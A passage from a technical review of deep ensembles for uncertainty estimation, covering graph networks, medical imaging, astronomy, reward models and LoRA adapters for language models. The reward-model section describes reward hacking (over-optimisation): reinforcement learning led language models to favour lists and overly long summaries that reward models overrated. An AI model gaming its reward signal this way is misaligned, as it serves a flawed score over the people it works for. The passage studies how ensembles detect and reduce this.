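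They then compressed and stretched the crystals by up to 10%. As the errors grew, the spread often levelled off or even shrank, whichever method they used. For stretched diamond, the networks predicted that the energy would flatten out, when it actually rises, and their spread stayed small. The stretched and compressed diamond arrangements had almost no overlap with the training data, which is when a user would most need a warning.

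### Graph networks that learn nearly the same function

The members' predictions are even more similar in graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked nodes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* covers seven datasets besides the road-network benchmark. It reports that averaging five members raised the likelihood of the test labels by about 1% or less in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images.

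Little of the gain came from the members' disagreement. The researchers combined the ensemble's mean with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member, and on two of three regression datasets this combination scored almost as well as the full ensemble. The members did have different weights, since averaging their weights generally produced a worse network than a typical member, but they computed nearly the same function. Using ten members made little difference.

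The members also agreed too much on shifted data. For one dataset, the researchers trained on nodes whose neighbours had few links to one another and tested on nodes whose neighbours had many. The ensemble explained 36% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 60% without the shift, but averaging still raised the likelihood by less than 3%.

The paper offers a partial explanation for predictions at individual nodes. Passing information between neighbours makes their predictions similar, which limits how much the members can differ. For a set of predictions f, the researchers define the Dirichlet energy

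E(f) = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs of nodes. Suppose that every member fits the training labels exactly and that the members' average energy is at most ρ. Then

total variance across seeds ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

The left side is the sum of the variances at all nodes. E_min is the lowest energy among predictions that fit the training labels. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which describes its links, after removing the rows and columns for the training nodes. This eigenvalue is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

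To prove this, let e be the difference between one member's predictions and the mean over all seeds. The members' average energy equals the energy of the mean plus the average energy of e. The mean also fits the training labels, so its energy is at least E_min, and the average energy of e is therefore at most ρ − E_min. Since e is zero at the training nodes, it can grow elsewhere only by changing along links, which takes energy. Dividing the limit on energy by λ gives a limit on variance.

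For example, suppose node B is linked to A and C, whose training labels are 0 and 2. Half the members predict 0.5 at B and half predict 1.5, so the variance is 0.25. Each member has an energy of 2.5, while the lowest possible energy is 2, which occurs when the prediction at B is 1. Since λ is 2, the bound is (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, which equals the variance. If smoothing had lowered every member's energy to 2, they would all have predicted 1.

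The theorem doesn't guarantee that ρ is small. Energy shrinks from layer to layer if the network's weights are small enough, but their size depends on training. The bound alone also doesn't explain why a Bayesian graph network did better than the ensemble on the road data.

Agreement was weaker on Chameleon, a dataset in which linked nodes tend to differ. Averaging raised the likelihood by about 14%, more than on any other dataset, but the gain was unstable and calibration got worse. A network needs higher-energy predictions to capture differences between neighbours, and this may leave more room for disagreement. But E_min also rises when the training labels differ across links. The bound therefore allows more disagreement on such graphs but doesn't guarantee it.

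### Cross-validation in medical imaging

In medical image segmentation, a network labels each point of a scan, for example by organ. A widely used program, nnU-Net, trains five networks by cross-validation, leaving out a different fifth of the data for each. Researchers often reuse these networks as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation.

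Disagreement in a cross-validation ensemble comes from both the different seeds and the missing data. One network may disagree with the rest about a rare disease because most of the examples were in the part left out of its training data. The disagreement includes some data uncertainty, which a deep ensemble leaves out, but the amount is wrong because any two networks share three-quarters of their training data. If each network just calculated the average of its training data, the variance across the five networks would be only a quarter of the variance across new datasets of the full size.

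Kirscher and colleagues compared five cross-validation networks with five networks trained from different seeds on all the data. They used three datasets in which several experts had marked each image.

| Measure | Ensemble | MRI scans | CT scans | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
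| Error after discarding uncertain cases (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 0.097 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Match with experts' disagreement (higher is better) | Cross-validation | 0.544 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.545 | 0.492 | 0.729 |

The deep ensemble was significantly better calibrated on all three datasets, while segmentation accuracy was nearly the same. Its better calibration may be partly because its members had 25% more training data. Isolating the effect of varying the data would require a deep ensemble trained on a single 80% subset.

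The second measure tests whether cases with more disagreement have larger errors. The researchers discarded the cases with the most disagreement first and averaged the error of the remaining cases over all discard rates. If cases were discarded in random order, this average would equal the error on all cases. Discarding by the deep ensemble's disagreement lowered it by about 37% on the MRI scans, 31% on the CT scans and 19% on the retina photographs, so disagreement did track error. The deep ensemble's advantage over cross-validation was small and not statistically significant.

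Cross-validation matched the experts' disagreement slightly better than deep ensembles did on the CT scans and retina photographs. Kirscher and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to represent ambiguity and deep ensembles to detect failures. But the experts disagreed because the images were ambiguous, and that uncertainty is largely aleatoric, so a closer match isn't evidence of a better epistemic estimate. The uncertainty measure also uses the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes more than the members' disagreement.

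### Real and false detections in telescope images

Astronomers look for supernovae by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one, but most of the resulting detections are false. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained 50 networks to recognise the real ones and tested them on 4,820 detections from 306 objects, which the team had labelled by hand. The ensemble had a lower negative log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout (0.314 against 0.334) but a higher calibration error (0.054 against 0.041).

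The researchers compared the spread with signs of difficulty rather than with error. The members tended to disagree more about faint detections and about supernovae far from their peak brightness. The spread had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.22 with the number of days from the peak. However, the relation with signal-to-noise ratio came mainly from real objects that the ensemble identified correctly, for which the correlation was −0.43. It was only −0.03 for false alarms and −0.11 for missed objects. A relation between spread and difficulty across all detections is therefore weak evidence that the spread can identify mistakes.

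### Correcting the bands and testing them on shifted data

If an ensemble's bands are too narrow, users can widen them with the help of held-out cases. Tangsali and colleagues multiplied each standard deviation by

s = √(average of eᵢ²/σᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the error at held-out point i and σᵢ is the ensemble's standard deviation there. If every error is three times the stated standard deviation, s is 3. They calculated s separately for pressure and for each of the three components of friction, using 100 fastbacks that they kept out of the final test. For the ensemble, s ranged from 2.6 to 3.4. Coverage rose to 95% on new fastbacks and was also about 95% on notchbacks and estates. On estates, the corrected coverage was 93% for dropout and 91% for the Gaussian process.

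The bands are more useful after this correction, but it doesn't make disagreement a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the factor s is fitted to errors from every source, including any noise in the data. The correction also leaves the ranking of points by spread unchanged within each output, so users still need to check separately whether points with larger spreads have larger errors.

Average coverage can be good even when an ensemble's spread grows too little under shift. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but its spread was only 11% larger. The coverage figures average pressure with the three friction components, whose relative errors rose by only 5% to 13%. A fixed s can't correct this because it multiplies the spread on both kinds of car by the same factor. The ensemble's average spread still distinguished estates from fastbacks with an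 AUROC of 0.88, so a user could have noticed that the estates were unfamiliar but underestimated how much the error had grown.

A correction fitted to familiar data can fail badly under a stronger shift. Tangsali and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, but not an ensemble, on wing sections. They fitted s at wing angles within the training range, and at angles outside that range the typical error was about twice the corrected standard deviation. Users should therefore hold out a whole car type, hospital or range of operating conditions, and compare how much the spread and the error each increase there. A random split can't test this because both parts contain the same kinds of case.

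## Language models whose members share pretrained weights

A language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, a long and expensive training run on a huge collection of text. Few groups can afford to pretrain five ensemble members separately, so researchers usually copy one pretrained model and fine-tune each copy on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The members start from almost the same weights and differ only in a small new output layer, in the order of the fine-tuning data, or in small trainable additions called adapters.

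The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W of size d × k unchanged and adds

ΔW = αBA

where B has size d × r, A has size r × k and α is a constant. Training changes only A and B. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix and r = 8, that means 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A usually starts with random values and B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero and every member begins as exactly the pretrained model. In the linear theory of wide networks, an ordinary ensemble's disagreement comes from its members' different starting functions. LoRA members have no such differences, so they can disagree only because their A matrices and data orders lead training in different directions.

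With the pretraining run in place of the training set, the law of total variance splits the variance of a prediction into variance between pretraining runs and variance between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights. An ensemble whose members share pretrained weights estimates only the variance between fine-tuning runs. An error that every pretraining run produces contributes to neither variance.

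The variance between fine-tuning runs can still be large. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, and the copies differed widely in accuracy on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. But this variance doesn't include the variation between pretraining runs. Even the full bootstrap estimate in Jain and Bates's experiment with news articles left it out, because they also fine-tuned a single pretrained model.

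### Early results from reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers give a pretrained model an output layer that produces a single number r and fine-tune it on pairs of answers that people have compared. They model the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They then use the scores to pick the best of several sampled answers, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models can help if its members disagree about those answers.

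Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers affects the predicted preference. If one ensemble member scores the answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, both predict the same preference, but the variance of their scores for each answer is 25. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, recommends a penalty that centres the scores around zero and warns that people often overlook this step.

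The first studies used models much smaller than today's. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned copies of models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters to judge summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialized output layer and its own resampled data. They used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons to label, but choosing those on which its members disagreed most did no better than choosing at random.

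To find out why, Gleave and Irving generated the labels with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability behind each label. The rank correlation between the members' variance and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Estimation noise can't explain the weak correlation with 42 members, since the relative standard error of the variance is only about 22% at that size. Gleave and Irving suspected the shared pretrained weights, but they didn't test members from different pretraining runs. A weak correlation alone doesn't establish this cause, since the correlation was even weaker in Mehdi and colleagues' test on molecules.

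Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data in place of human judges. Five smaller reward models, which differed in their random output layers and data order, learned from those labels. The researchers then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance.

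Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final quality, as judged by the large model, by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, picking by the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two methods, which take disagreement between members into account, avoided it. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

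### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of shared pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. Each model then picked the best of 64 summaries, and the researchers compared the models' scores and picks.

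| Parameters | Score by the model that picked | Score by models with the same pretraining | Score by models with different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

When a model picks the summaries it scores highest, a second model gives them lower scores, because the first model tends to pick summaries that it overrates. The drop was only about a quarter to a half as large when the two models had the same pretraining as when their pretraining differed. Comparing models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the overrating.

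Ensembles of five separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter reward models picked summaries that beat the original language model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, separate pretraining still gave better results for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for dialogue. The pretraining runs also used different samples of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

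The best ensemble did not improve when disagreement was penalised by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean score. Its win rate with this penalty was 89.5%. Its advantage therefore came from averaging more varied models, not from the penalty.

Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. All the members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model's outputs had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

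### Small output layers

An ensemble uses even less memory when its members share the whole network except the output layer. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three linear output layers led to about the same final quality as three full reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on one model with about 2 billion parameters. The ten layers had 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble took up 9.3 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten full models.

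The ten output layers still disagreed, but the source of their disagreement is questionable because the loss for a linear output layer is convex when the rest of the network is fixed. Different seeds then give different answers only if training stops early or the data leaves some combination of weights undetermined.

A Bayesian method can calculate the uncertainty of a linear output layer without an ensemble. Let z be the features that the fixed network computes for an answer. The Laplace approximation gives the score a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with

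H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the prior. (This version leaves out weights that depend on the predicted probabilities.) The uncertainty is large if z points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed. Like the ensemble of output layers, this method takes the features as given, so it can't reveal an error in them.

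*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian output layer with ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on three preference datasets. Its main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian output layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with fixed features did well when the starting model had already learned to judge answers, while LoRA ensembles and dropout did better when starting from a general-purpose model. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require.

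### LoRA ensembles and Bayesian adapters

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for LLaMA-13b. The model takes up 25 GB and each adapter only 30 MB, but making a prediction still requires running every member. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the ensembles were generally more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters, and they improved on Monte Carlo dropout. They were also much more accurate than ensembles that retrained only the last layer (83% against 52% on one set). Data order contributed more to the gain than the adapters' starting weights did.

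The ensembles could still be badly overconfident. After training on 411 science and mathematics questions, one ensemble had an accuracy of 41% and a negative log-likelihood of 4.04, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. Preventing the most severe overconfidence took a strong penalty on the adapter weights, not just ensembling.

Later papers interpret the disagreement between adapters in Bayesian terms. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats the adapters as an approximate posterior, and *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses their mutual information at each token as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Every member has the same frozen weights, so neither estimate includes uncertainty about those weights.

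Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement shared training removes. They trained small language models, made copies partway through, and continued each copy with a different data order. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445

Copies of a model that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independent runs. By extrapolation, copies that separate with 10% of training left would lose 82%. Pairs of LoRA adapters added after 62.5% of training disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies made at the same point. Together, these results suggest that the adapter pairs kept only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent runs. However, the copies continued training on the same kind of text, and fine-tuning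 on a new task might make them differ more.

Full independence doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. The ensemble in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) predicts a robot's motion, and its members share most of their layers. Training them independently halved the overconfidence, but at the longest prediction horizon reported, intervals that should have contained 68% of outcomes still contained only 15%.

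Bayesian adapters replace the single trained adapter with a distribution over its weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) had the highest average accuracy in a comparison on Llama-2-7B, with a calibration error of 5.0%. A Laplace approximation had a lower calibration error, 4.8%, but was 1.8 points less accurate. The baselines included dropout and checkpoints from one training run but not separately seeded adapters, so the comparison doesn't show whether Bayesian adapters do better than seed ensembles.

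Bayesian adapters can also become poorly calibrated under distribution shift. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives results for several LoRA-based uncertainty methods. One of them, C-LoRA, had a calibration error of 6.5% on questions like those it was trained on, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics questions.

### Several answers from one model

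Users often estimate a language model's uncertainty without an ensemble by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The answers vary because the program draws each word at random from the model's predicted probabilities. The seed for these draws is different from an ensemble member's seed, which controls how that member was trained.

Drawing more samples from one member, with weights fixed at wₘ, only improves the estimate of p(y | x, wₘ). The variation among those samples can be used to estimate that member's entropy, but estimating mutual information requires comparing the distributions of different members. If a model gives a wrong date with 99% probability, ten sampled answers will all contain that date about 90% of the time, even if a model trained from another seed would give a different date. Conversely, a request for any prime number below 20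 can produce varied answers even though the model has nothing left to learn about the question.

Sampling can still reveal ignorance, because a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over several answers when it can't tell which is right. It fails when the model is confidently wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models can reveal those errors. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers and defined epistemic uncertainty as

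average similarity within one model's answers − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

If the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.40, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.55. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than correct ones. Adding this measure to the variation within one model improved error detection across ten tasks. The comparison used ten answers in each case, either ten from one model or two from each of five, which requires access to all five.

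*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found the same pattern in programming. Single models often produced the same wrong program repeatedly, and combining programs from two different models exposed many of these errors.

These results support comparing different models, but they aren't evidence about seed disagreement, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. There is little direct evidence on seeds for large language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models, including some that differ only in their seed, with larger reference models. For the larger models tested, disagreement ranked pieces of text by estimated error better than a single model's entropy did. This test would not detect errors that the reference model shares.

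Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a model that answered "A" to 81% of multiple-choice questions in their original order. This habit produces correct answers when "A" happens to be right, so models that share it can be right or wrong together without sharing any knowledge of the subject.
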